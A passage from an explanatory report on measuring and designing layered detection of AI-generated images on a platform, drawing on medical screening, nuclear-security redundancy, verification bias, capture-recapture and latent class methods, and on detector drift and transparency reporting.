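
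#### Choosing which images to review again

The rule also shows how many synthetic images a queue must contain to be worth reviewing. If a share *q* of the queue is synthetic, review pays when

*q* × Se × *V* > (1 − *q*) × (1 − Sp) × *F* + *R*

With the values above, *q* has to exceed 6.9%. The second-round queue is slightly below that, at 5.7%, so a platform might do better by reviewing only part of it again.

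Suppose the first reviewers rate how suspicious each image looks, and the most suspicious quarter of the images they clear contains 60% of the synthetic ones they missed. That quarter would be 13.6% synthetic. A second reviewer who caught 70% of the synthetic images in it would produce a surplus of about 11,300 a day, while one who caught 30% would produce a loss of about 1,400. Actual results would probably be somewhat worse, since authentic images that look suspicious to one person are likely to look suspicious to the next.

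### The sixth stool test

Medicine has a famous example of an average that hid a last step of little value. In the 1970s the American Cancer Society recommended screening for bowel cancer with six stool tests in a row, using guaiac to detect blood. In 1975 Neuhauser and Lewicki asked in the *New England Journal of Medicine* what the sixth test added.

*Cost-effectiveness analysis* (Baker, 1999) sets out their calculation. Of 10,000 people, 72 have cancer. Each stool test detects 11 of every 12 cancers, whatever earlier tests found, and gives a false positive for 3% of healthy people. Anyone who tests positive takes no more stool tests and has a follow-up examination, which the calculation includes in the cost.

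| Test | Extra cancers found | Extra cost | Average cost per cancer so far | Cost per extra cancer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 66 | $77,550 | $1,175 | $1,175 |
| Second | 5.5 | $30,206 | $1,507 | $5,492 |
| Third | 0.458 | $22,527 | $1,811 | $49,150 |
| Fourth | 0.038 | $17,934 | $2,059 | $469,545 |
| Fifth | 0.003 | $15,038 | $2,267 | $4,724,666 |
| Sixth | 0.0003 | $12,494 | $2,441 | $47,104,652 |

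Six tests cost $2,441 per cancer found, but the sixth test costs $47 million for each additional cancer it finds. According to Baker, the Society later cut the number of tests it recommended.

The right number of tests also depends on the value of finding a cancer. For comparison, Baker cites kidney dialysis, which cost upwards of $50,000 a year per patient, and an American town that spent over $1 million to rescue a child from a well. A limit of $50,000 per cancer would just allow the third test, and a limit of $1 million would allow the fourth but not the fifth.

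The $47 million figure has critics. Brown and Burrows (1990) subtitled their reply, *The sixth stool guaiac test*, "$47 Million that never was". Gatsonis (1990) commented in the same journal issue, in *The long debate on the sixth guaiac test*.

The figure depends heavily on the assumption that a single test catches 92% of cancers, but later estimates for guaiac tests range from about 30% to 57%. If each test caught half of the remaining cancers, the sixth would find about 1.1 of the 72, at a cost of roughly $11,000 each.

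The assumption that the tests are independent matters just as much. Suppose the first test still finds 66 cancers, but some of the other six rarely bleed, so each later test finds only 30% of the remaining cancers. At the original prices, the second test would cost about $17,000 per extra cancer found, three times the published figure. The sixth would cost about $29,000, less than a thousandth of the published figure, because the earlier tests would have missed many more cancers.

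A platform could make the same mistake by measuring one reviewer's sensitivity and calculating what additional reviewers would find. When reviewers tend to miss the same items, the second round finds less than the independence formula predicts, but much later rounds can find more than it predicts. The reasoning about marginal cost holds either way, but the platform has to measure what each added round finds.

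### Net benefit and changing the values

Doctors often compare tests using net benefit, a measure that Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced in *Decision curve analysis*. It counts true positives and subtracts false positives at an exchange rate:

Net benefit = π × Se − (1 − π) × (1 − Sp) × *w*

The weight *w* is the harm from one false positive divided by the value of one true positive. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare the calculation to working out a wine importer's profit, which requires converting euros spent into dollars before subtracting them from dollars earned.

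People may find it easier to choose a probability than a weight. In Vickers and colleagues' example, a doctor would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, and so should order a biopsy when the chance of such a cancer exceeds 10%. The odds at that threshold are 1 to 9, so *w* is 1/9, which means the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

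*Decision curve analysis revisited* shows that acting on a case is worthwhile when its probability exceeds *L* / (*L* + *P*), where *L* is the loss from acting on a healthy person and *P* is the profit from acting on a sick one. For the platform, this threshold is 5 / (5 + 20), or 20%, and *w* is 0.25.

About 30% of the second reviewer's flags are correct, so the platform should act on them if it already has them, but it shouldn't pay for a second round of review to get them. Only 12% of the third reviewer's flags are correct, so a third round would do more harm than good even if it were free.

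Net benefit can also include the burden of testing. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people one would be willing to give a perfect test to find one case. If the answer is 40, each test subtracts 1/40 of a true positive. The platform's values give the same figure, since a review counts as a loss of 0.5 and a catch as a gain of 20. The next table gives the daily net benefit in catches, so a score of 8,755 is as good as catching 8,755 synthetic images with no false flags and no reviews.

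| Design | Synthetic images caught | False flags | Net benefit before review costs | Net benefit after review costs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Provenance check alone | 9,000 | 980 | 8,755 | 8,755 |
| (c) with one reviewer | 15,160 | 5,875 | 13,691 | 12,247 |
| (c) with two reviewers | 17,008 | 10,281 | 14,438 | 11,827 |
| (c) with three reviewers | 17,562 | 14,246 | 14,001 | 10,379 |
| Act on every flag from the check or classifier | 17,800 | 49,931 | 5,317 | 5,317 |
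| (b) Reviewers see everything the check passes | 16,700 | 98,882 | −8,020 | −32,771 |

At these values, design (b) is worse than having no detection at all.

The values are judgements, and a different platform could reasonably choose others. Vickers and colleagues recommend plotting net benefit over the whole range of reasonable thresholds and choosing a test that does best throughout. If reviewers err independently, any one of these changes would make the second round worthwhile:

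- a catch is worth more than 24.6 instead of 20
- a false flag costs less than 3.1 instead of 5
- a review costs less than 0.32 instead of 0.5

None of these changes is large, so the case against the second round is weak under independence. It is much stronger if the second reviewer finds only 30% of what the first missed. Each extra catch then costs 29.5 in reviews and 27.8 in false flags, so removing either cost alone would not justify the round. With both costs, a catch would have to be worth more than 57. The platform should therefore find out how many of the first reviewer's misses a second one catches before arguing about the exact harm of a false flag.

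### The ceiling on reviewers and the gain from better marking

Adding reviewers cannot raise design (c)'s sensitivity above 89%. The provenance check catches 45% of synthetic images, and the classifier sends reviewers 80% of the other 55%, so the pipeline can catch at most 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.89 of them.

If reviewers err independently, one brings sensitivity to 75.8%, two to 85.0% and three to 87.8%. Further rounds of review would bring it close to 89%, but would also eventually flag almost all of the authentic images in the queue. The platform would then be paying a very large wage bill for almost the same results as acting on every classifier flag without review.

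To get past the ceiling, the platform has to change what happens before review. It could send reviewers the images that the classifier does not flag, but finding each additional synthetic image would take 605 reviews and produce about 60 false flags.

Better marking is more promising than a second reviewer, who would add almost three times as many catches but lose money. If coverage rose from 0.60 to 0.70, the provenance check would catch 1,500 more images a day. The classifier and reviewers would have caught 840 of these anyway, so the net gain is 660. Reviewers would also no longer need to check the 1,200 of those 1,500 images that the classifier would have sent them. At the values above, these gains are worth 13,800 a day, with no increase in false flags.

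Coverage depends mostly on other companies. If the images that gain marks are mostly harmless, the extra catches from higher coverage may be worth less than 20 each on average.

The platform has more control over the read rate. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.85 would add 528 net catches and save 960 reviews, worth 11,040 a day. If this required running another company's detector with a false-positive rate of 0.001, the detector would add about 980 false flags, costing 4,900, and would still be worth adding. If its false-positive rate were above about 0.0023, the false flags would cost more than the improvement is worth.

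### Adding cytology to HPV testing

A test can work well alone and still make a poor second layer. Cervical screening programmes can test for the human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers, or use cytology, where a laboratory checks cells from the cervix for abnormalities. Some programmes use both (cotesting) and follow up women with an abnormal result on either test.

Gottschlich, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *HPV, Cytology, and Cotest Cervical Cancer Screening and the Risk of Precancer*, followed 8,078 Canadian women for up to ten years after a cotest. Nine years after a negative HPV test, whatever the cytology result, 0.41% of women had been diagnosed with precancer. The figure was 0.37% for women with negative results on both tests and 1.28% for those with normal cytology, whatever the HPV result.

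Laboratories examined cells from 7,634 women with negative HPV tests. Only 69 of these women had abnormal cytology, and they accounted for three of the 100 precancers found, so laboratories examined cells from about 2,500 HPV-negative women for each of those three. Gottschlich and colleagues calculate that doctors would have to examine 25 women with a negative HPV test and abnormal cytology to find one additional precancer, compared with about three women who were positive on both tests. They conclude that cotesting may bring limited benefits at a higher cost.

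Timing also limits what cytology adds, because it finds the fewest cases when early detection would help most. OncLive's *Cotesting unlikely to detect more cervical cancers than HPV testing alone* reports a study by Schiffman and colleagues of women's tests before a cancer diagnosis. In tests taken at least a year before diagnosis, HPV testing was positive in 62.8% of cases and cytology in 28.7%. In tests from the last year, the two were almost equal, at 89.2% and 86.3%.

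According to *Early adoption of innovation in HPV prevention strategies*, adding cytology raises average sensitivity by 5% for moderate or worse precancers and 2% for severe ones, but lowers specificity. The paper cites an estimate that the extra sensitivity helps as few as five women per million a year.

In one set of hospital results, however, two screening tests showed no sign of tending to miss the same cancers. *Outcomes of prior cervical cytology and HR-HPV testing in women* reviewed the earlier tests of women who later received a diagnosis. Among those with invasive cancer, HPV testing alone had been positive for 92.7%, cytology for 89.1%, and at least one of the two for 99.6%. If the tests had erred independently, the combined figure would have been 99.2%.

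That agreement may partly result from how the cases were found. Doctors are less likely to investigate a woman with two negative results, so a cancer that both tests missed was less likely to enter the data. A platform would have the same problem if it judged a second layer using only synthetic images that one of its layers had found. The sample would exclude images that every layer missed, so the layers together would appear to catch nearly everything.

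### Layers that do harm

An extra layer can use more resources than its benefits justify, and it can also make the existing layers less effective. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States moved quickly to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could reduce security.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, takes up Sagan's three reasons:

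- Common-mode error, where one fault defeats every layer at once. A second aircraft engine helps if the first stops, but it is also another engine that could catch fire and bring down the plane. Among guards, the equivalent is an insider who works for the attackers.
- Social shirking, where people take less care because they expect a colleague to do the job.
- Overcompensation, where people take more risks because the system seems safer.

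Adding another layer of review could cause three problems for a platform. Every extra reviewer is another person who could leak what the classifier looks for. A first reviewer who knows that a second will check the same image may look less carefully. Managers who see that there are several layers may also relax the rules for uploads.

Shirking can cancel the entire gain from a second reviewer. If one reviewer working alone catches 70% of the synthetic images in the queue, two equally careful reviewers whose errors are independent catch 91%. If working as a pair makes each less careful, so that each catches only 60%, together they catch 84%. At 45% each, they catch about 70%, the same as one careful reviewer, and the platform has paid for nearly twice as many reviews.

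Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that nobody knows how strong these effects are. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Assuming independence, two guards would stop 84% of attacks, four would stop 76%, and six would stop none. But if each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current level, total effectiveness rises to almost 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards. Bunn thinks a proportional reduction is more realistic, since many sites use large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't think six guards are useless.

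Adding guards can even make each one more effective. Bunn cites guards at some American nuclear plants who said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and who might stay if there were more of them. Reviewers don't face that danger, but a moderator with an impossible queue might also stop trying, and might be more careful if more reviewers made the workload manageable.

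Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supports part of the warning. Common-mode errors made security fall as the guard force grew, and shirking wasted effort and made those errors worse. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security, but it left the system more exposed to a common-mode error. The simulation shows what would happen if these effects were strong enough, but Bunn's question of how strong they are remains open.

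How an organisation staffs an extra layer also matters. Bunn cites signs that some American nuclear plants met new security requirements by making guards work longer hours and hiring in a hurry, with less training and weaker background checks. A platform that asks its existing reviewers to do the second round in overtime could likewise lower the quality of the first.

#### Delay

A second round can also slow down the first. Suppose the platform has 25 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, who can do 72,000 reviews a day. They can keep up with one round, which takes 57,751 reviews a day, but not with two, which take 104,447. If both rounds share one queue, the backlog grows by about 32,000 reviews a day, and after a week a new image waits more than three days for its first review.

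Waiting makes each catch less valuable, because people see most posts soon after they go up. A first-round catch has to be worth at least 8.7 to cover its share of the cost of reviews and false flags. If the value of a catch starts at 20 and halves every day, it drops below 8.7 after about 29 hours. The overloaded queue would then make even the first round lose money.

The platform can avoid this by giving first reviews priority and doing second reviews only when staff would otherwise be idle. Second reviews would then cost very little, so they might be worth doing, but only if the second reviewer finds enough of what the first missed.

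### When one miss is very costly

Extra layers make more sense where a single miss can do great damage. A bank that checks photographs of identity documents may lose thousands of dollars to one convincing fake, while a false alarm delays an honest customer by a few minutes.

Suppose a catch there is worth 500 and the other values are unchanged. Even a second reviewer who finds only 30% of the remaining fakes is then worth adding if more than 0.7% of the images the first reviewer cleared are synthetic. If a catch is worth 20, that share must exceed 15%.

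Slower methods also become worthwhile when a catch is worth more. A five-minute search for an image's source takes as long as 30 ordinary reviews, so it costs 15. If the search finds half of the synthetic images and raises no false alarms, its average return is at most 10 when a catch is worth 20, so it is never worthwhile. When a catch is worth 500, the search is worthwhile for any group of images that is more than 6% synthetic.

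Bunn describes a similar rule in nuclear security, the two-man rule, which requires at least two people to be present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. The United States applies it to handling nuclear weapons, and the forces that guard Russia's weapons use a three-man rule. Like the confirmation rule, it stops one person from causing serious harm alone. On a platform, it would suit an irreversible step such as permanently deleting evidence of a possible war crime.

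American regulators also set different security levels for different sites. Weapons facilities must be able to defeat a larger attacking force than commercial power plants, and some lower-risk sites have no set requirement. A platform can likewise reserve second reviews for election posts or requests for money.

If misses do enough harm, though, it may be better to act before any human review. Vickers and colleagues find that a patient extremely worried about cancer should skip the extra test and go straight to a biopsy, because the test would miss some cancers. Human review in design (c) has the same drawback, since reviewers clear some synthetic images that the classifier correctly flagged.

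If the penalty for a false flag is still 5, acting on every classifier flag beats a single round of review once a catch is worth more than about 73. When a catch is worth 100, acting on every flag also beats any number of review rounds if each later reviewer finds only 30% of what remains. But it produces so many false flags that it suits a brief, reversible measure far better than an account suspension. The platform could hold back a flagged image for a few minutes and release it when a reviewer clears it. The hold limits the harm of a false flag, but a synthetic image that the reviewer mistakes for a real one will still get through.

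## Checking error rates in operation

A platform learns about many of its false flags because people complain when it labels their real photographs as AI. It rarely learns about the synthetic images it misses, because their uploaders won't appeal and nobody else has much reason to look at them again. In design (c), where a classifier chooses which unmarked images the reviewers see, 4,840 synthetic images a day pass as authentic.

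### Verification bias

Verification bias is the error that arises when a test's result affects whether anyone checks the truth. Suppose investigators examine 2,000 of the images that the platform flagged and 2,000 of those it passed, and always reach the right answer:

| | Synthetic | Authentic | Investigated | All such images in a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 1,441 | 559 | 2,000 | 21,035 |
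| Passed | 10 | 1,990 | 2,000 | 978,965 |

The platform's sensitivity is 75.8% and its specificity is 99.4%. Calculated directly from this sample, sensitivity would be 99.3%, because the platform had flagged 1,441 of the 1,451 synthetic images, and specificity would be 78%. These figures are wrong because the investigators reviewed about one in ten of the flagged images but only one in 490 of the passed ones, so the sample contains far too few misses and too few correctly passed images.

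Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It applies the share of synthetic images in each sample to the whole group that the sample came from:

Se = (*N*₁ × *s*₁) / (*N*₁ × *s*₁ + *N*₀ × *s*₀)

Here *N*₁ and *N*₀ are the numbers of flagged and passed images, and *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the shares of investigated images in each group that are synthetic. The table gives 15,156 / (15,156 + 4,895), or 75.6%.

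The correction works only if the choice of which passed images to investigate has nothing to do with whether they are synthetic. User reports break this assumption, because people report images that look wrong. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends checking a random share of the people who test negative. Without that check, there may be very little data to work with. In the paper's prostate cancer data, 221 of 403 men were negative on all three screening tests. Only one of the 221 had a biopsy, because a computer program had detected a lesion, so the correction has to estimate the cancer rate among the other 220 from his result alone.

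Counting only the misses that users and fact-checkers expose would also make the platform overestimate its sensitivity. If they eventually exposed a tenth of its misses, the platform would count 484 and calculate a sensitivity of 97%.

*Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) calculates the error that arises when a second test is used only on cases the first one passed. Its model is based on breast screening, with MRI after a normal mammogram. A cancer that both tests miss is counted as a healthy breast unless the woman happens to have a procedure that reveals it, as 10% do. MRI's true sensitivity in the model is 86%, but the study's estimate would be about 96%. The error is larger when measuring what MRI adds, because the same figures imply that it catches only 71% of the cancers that mammograms miss. In one real trial the paper cites,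 81 of 335 cancers were missed by both tests and the usual year of follow-up, and the trial's researchers found them only because they had planned extra follow-up.

Uneven checking can make the worse of two tests look better, as Glueck, Lamb and colleagues (2009) show in *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests*. In their example, one test is positive for 43 people with the disease, but only 23 of them are counted because the other 20 never have the follow-up examination. A platform could make the same mistake when comparing a new classifier with its current one, because it investigates images that the current one flags and ignores most of those that only the new one would flag.

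### Auditing a random sample of passed images

The most direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of passed images by tracing the source, asking the uploader for the original file or examining the file's structure. But only about 0.5% of passed images are synthetic, so the resulting estimate is imprecise. A sample of 2,000 that contains 10 synthetic images is compatible with about 2,350 to 8,980 misses a day, which puts sensitivity between 63% and 87%.

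With so few finds, a single image can change the estimate substantially. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients, 40 of whom have a biopsy despite a normal scan. The scan's corrected sensitivity is 77% if two of the 40 have cancer and 87% if only one does.

Investigating a larger sample of 2,000 images at five minutes each would take about 21 shifts, as much work as a full day of ordinary review. The platform could instead investigate 500 a day for four weeks, which would take about five shifts a day and produce 14,000 results. If it picked all the images at random, it would find about 69 synthetic ones and could estimate sensitivity at between 71% and 80%.

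It can do better by sampling the riskier groups more heavily. Suppose that, among the images the classifier passes, the 5% with the highest scores contain 80% of the synthetic ones:

| Group of passed images | Images a day | Synthetic | Investigated in four weeks | Expected finds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged by the classifier, cleared by a reviewer | 46,696 | 2,640 | 3,500 | 198 |
| Passed by the classifier, top 5% of scores | 46,613 | 1,760 | 3,500 | 132 |
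| Passed by the classifier, all others | 885,656 | 440 | 7,000 | 3 or 4 |

The platform multiplies the synthetic share in each sample by the size of its group and adds the results. With the same number of investigations, the range for sensitivity narrows to about 73–78%. The low-risk group needs half of the investigations because it is so large that even a tiny error in its rate would noticeably affect the estimate.

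Pinterest has used this approach every day for over a year to measure how many views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a sample in which an item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score. The calculation divides by that chance, so a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Weighting by risk found 6 to 11 times as many violating items with the same number of labels. In a simulation, moderate weighting narrowed the margin of error by 46%. Very heavy weighting made the margin almost three times as wide as moderate weighting did, because a violating item found in a rarely sampled group then has a large effect on the estimate.

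Investigators also need an extremely low false-positive rate. If they wrongly called 0.5% of authentic images synthetic, they would double the apparent number of misses, and sensitivity would seem to be 61%. An ordinary reviewer with a specificity of 0.90 would wrongly flag 199 images in a sample that contains ten synthetic ones. Signs of an unreliable audit therefore include frequent disagreement between two investigators about the same images and an estimate that depends mostly on one or two images called synthetic in the low-risk group. Before accepting an unusual result, Pinterest sends experts the items that influenced it most.

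### Planting images of known origin

A platform can avoid searching for synthetic images it missed by uploading images whose origin it already knows, much as Indicator did with its test posts. Staff upload new synthetic images and documented photographs through ordinary accounts, keep them out of public feeds, and count how many each layer flags. With 1,000 synthetic images, a sensitivity of 75.8% has a margin of error under three percentage points.

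That figure applies to the planted images, which may be easier to detect than the synthetic images the system normally receives. Staff will tend to use well-known generators and simple prompts, and to upload the files directly without disguising them. Similarly, a publisher that planted only text from simple prompts would conclude that its detector caught nearly everything, but the three detectors Epoch AI tested missed 10–18% of the passages that imitated a particular author.

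The planted images must also be absent from the classifier's training data. When Visokay and colleagues estimated how much of the web is AI-written, they found that one of their detectors had been trained on part of one of its test collections. Leaving that collection out lowered the detector's measured sensitivity on fully AI-written English from 90% to about 73%.

Planted authentic items can be too easy as well. Visokay and colleagues set the same detector to flag 1% of human text in a standard collection, but on real web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The false flags clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates were triggering the detector. A platform can run the same check on images from its own archive that predate image generators, though old photographs lack the AI processing that some newer phones apply.

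If planted images suggest a sensitivity of 90% and the audit's range is 73–78%, the platform should believe the audit and plant harder images.

### Estimating the total from the overlap of two layers

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by tagging one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next. This is capture–recapture. If the first catch has *n*₁ fish, the second has *n*₂ and *m* fish are in both, the estimated total is

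*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

To use this formula, the platform runs its classifier on every image, including any the provenance check has already flagged, and investigates a sample of each layer's flags to remove the false ones. If the layers err independently, the check finds 9,000 synthetic images and the classifier finds 16,000, including 7,200 that the check also found. The formula then gives the correct total of 20,000 without anyone examining a passed image.

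Removing the false flags is essential. They greatly increase the classifier's count but hardly affect the overlap, so using the raw flags would give a total of about 89,000.

The estimate is too low if the layers tend to miss the same images (a positive covariance). Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the images that the check finds and 72% of the rest. It still catches 16,000 overall, but the overlap rises to 8,100 and the estimated total drops to 17,778. Together, the two layers miss 3,100 images instead of 2,200, but the formula gives about 880.

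Visokay and colleagues tested whether their text detectors made errors independently. Their two main detectors wrongly flagged the same human texts about as often as chance would predict, but their misses on one collection of AI text had a correlation of 0.27. The researchers left out a third detector, from the same developer as one of the first two, because its errors were even less independent. It missed 36% of the AI texts that the developer's other detector had missed, but only 4% of those the other had caught.

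A platform should therefore treat a capture–recapture total as a probable minimum. The platform can repeat the calculation with another pair of layers, such as the classifier and source tracing. If the totals differ by more than their margins of error, at least one pair isn't independent or doesn't cover the same images.

### Latent class models

Sometimes nobody can establish the truth even about a flagged item, such as a heavily compressed image with no earlier copy online. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* describes the same difficulty in malaria testing, where researchers judge new tests against expert microscopy even though they usually don't know how accurate the microscopist is.

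A latent class model treats each item's true status as unknown and looks for the error rates that best explain how often the layers agree. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests in two populations can provide enough information. In each population, researchers count the items that both tests flag, that only the first flags and that only the second flags. That makes six counts for six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the base rate π in each population. The share of items that both tests flag, for example, should be

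Se₁ × Se₂ × π + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − π)

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions: the base rates must differ between the two populations, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the tests must err independently. A platform could compare product advertisements with family photographs, but it is doubtful that each test would have the same error rates on both, because the images may come from different generators and be edited differently.

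The method also needs a lot of data. In simulations for a cattle tuberculosis test, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* found that about 50,000 samples would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about five percentage points. That is a lot of blood tests, but a platform can run two detectors on 50,000 images in minutes and does not need to label them.

Visokay and colleagues used a more flexible model of this kind to estimate the error rates of their second detector, Binoculars, on web pages. The estimated sensitivity and specificity summed to almost exactly 1, as they would if the detector flagged pages at random, yet it had caught between 36% and 73% of AI text in test collections. Web pages may be much harder to classify, or one of the model's assumptions may be wrong. When a model's estimated error rates conflict with direct tests in this way, a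 platform needs an audit to find out why.

The model also contains no definition of "synthetic", so if both layers flag heavy retouching, it may estimate how common heavy retouching is instead of how common synthetic content is.

### Why measured rates go out of date

The best evidence on ageing classifiers comes from Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*. They collected about 10,900 AI-generated images that people had posted on X between 2023 and 2025 and that other users had identified in fact-checking notes, along with as many real images that had misleading captions. They then ran six unchanged detection systems on them. These are the sensitivities they report for four of the systems:

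| System | Early 2023 images | Late 2025 images |
|---|---:|---:|
| RINE (specialised detector) | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| B-Free (specialised detector) | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B (general AI model) | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general AI model) | 61.1% | 45.7% |

An AI model helped label the images, but a manual check confirmed 91% of the "AI-generated" labels, so the model's errors were probably too few to explain falls this large.

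False-positive rates stayed roughly stable throughout, so user complaints would have given no warning. If the invented platform's classifier declined as much as RINE, its sensitivity would drop from 0.80 to 0.42 and the whole pipeline's from 75.8% to 61%. But the share of correct flags would fall only from 72% to 68%. The platform would act on about 2,900 fewer images a day, which its managers could easily mistake for a fall in synthetic uploads. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes the same risk for AI-art detectors, where the gap can grow unnoticed while the detector stays unchanged.

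Some classifiers lose much less performance on newer generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compared several detectors' AUROC on 33 generators with their AUROC on the 14 released after December 2024. One detector fell from 91.5% to 85.6%, while another stayed at about 82%. To predict how a classifier will perform on future generators, a platform can ask the vendor for results ordered by generator release date. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) orders its benchmark this way, training detectors on older generators and testing them on newer ones.

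A generator's age alone isn't a reliable guide to how far to trust a detector's scores. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) tested 21 generators from 2016 to 2024. Once the researchers allowed for how well the detector recognised each generator's output, release date added no significant information about how far to trust the scores. Twenty-one generators are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the result supports recording errors by generator instead of assuming a steady yearly decline.

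Rates can also change overnight for reasons unrelated to the classifier. A new compression setting in the platform's app can destroy watermarks that used to survive. New marking laws should raise coverage, but they also change which synthetic images remain unmarked. If coverage rose from 0.60 to 0.75, the provenance check would catch 11,250 images a day instead of 9,000, and the pipeline's sensitivity would reach 81% with the other layers unchanged. But the remaining 8,750 images would include a larger share from people who avoid marks on purpose. If the classifier and reviewers together caught 45% of the 8,750 instead of 56%, sensitivity would be 76%, almost the same as before coverage rose. Article 50's deadline for older systems passed on 2 December 2026, so error rates from November may already be wrong.

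When people learn what the platform detects and adapt to evade it, planted images may not reveal the change, because the staff who make those images haven't adapted in the same way. If results on planted images stay steady while the audit finds more misses, that is a sign of evasion.

### What to log and when to remeasure

For every image, the platform should keep each layer's score and verdict, the software's version and threshold, the upload route, and whether the reviewer saw a machine's result. It can use the scores to calculate how a different threshold would have changed the verdicts. For every audited image, it should also keep the probability of selecting that image, which it needs to correct for weighted sampling. Pinterest stores these probabilities along with the version of each rule and model that produced a label.

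A reasonable timetable would be:

| What to measure | Routine interval | Measure again at once after |
|---|---|---|
| Read rate and software false alarms, with planted images | Weekly | An app, compression or detector update |
| Classifier sensitivity for each major generator | Monthly | The launch of a popular generator |
| Misses by the whole pipeline, from the audit | Monthly | A fall in planted results or a serious miss |
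| Coverage | Quarterly | A new marking law or a generator's change of policy |
| Reviewers' sensitivity and specificity | Quarterly | New guidelines, tools or quotas |

Small weekly samples can reveal only large changes. With 400 planted synthetic images a week, the platform would have a good chance of noticing a week-to-week drop of eight or nine percentage points. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each policy area and can detect relative changes of about 5–6.5% between weeks. When an alert goes off, Pinterest first relabels the same items, in case the labelling model has changed rather than the content.

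Most changes in error rates require a new threshold or a retrained classifier. The platform should reconsider the design only when the new rates change which design performs best. At the values used earlier, human review is worthwhile only if more than 6.9% of the queue is synthetic. In design (c), the synthetic share starts at 15.2%. If the classifier's performance declined as much as RINE's, that share would fall to 8.7%, and review would still be worthwhile. If the classifier's sensitivity fell below about 0.33, review would no longer be worthwhile, and the platform would need a better classifier or a different design.

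### What platforms publish

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires companies to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission explains. Reports for the second half of 2025 were the first to use a common template. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight platforms, including these:

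| Platform | Accuracy | Precision (PPV) | Recall (sensitivity) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

The figures cover all kinds of rule-breaking, not just synthetic content. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though, by its own figures, its system misses nearly half of all violations. The recall figures are too far apart to measure the same thing.

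TikTok's reported recall looks like it has verification bias. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok said that its automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions later proved correct. These figures match its reported recall and precision. The 93.8% therefore seems to be a share of the violations TikTok found, which excludes any that nobody found.

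Definitions can also change between reports. TikTok (2025) reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, compared with 91.8% under the new template. A different calculation is a more likely explanation than a sudden drop in accuracy.

Outside audits have been less favourable. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) found that only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation and disinformation in its sample, across the platforms it studied, carried a visible label. This figure measures how often content was labelled, which may differ from how often it was detected.

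No large platform seems to publish how much synthetic content it misses. Pinterest describes its sampling method in detail but keeps the levels for sensitive policies confidential. To let outsiders calculate a sensitivity and its margin of error, a platform would have to publish how many items it flagged correctly, how many passed items it investigated, how it chose those passed items, and how many of them were synthetic.
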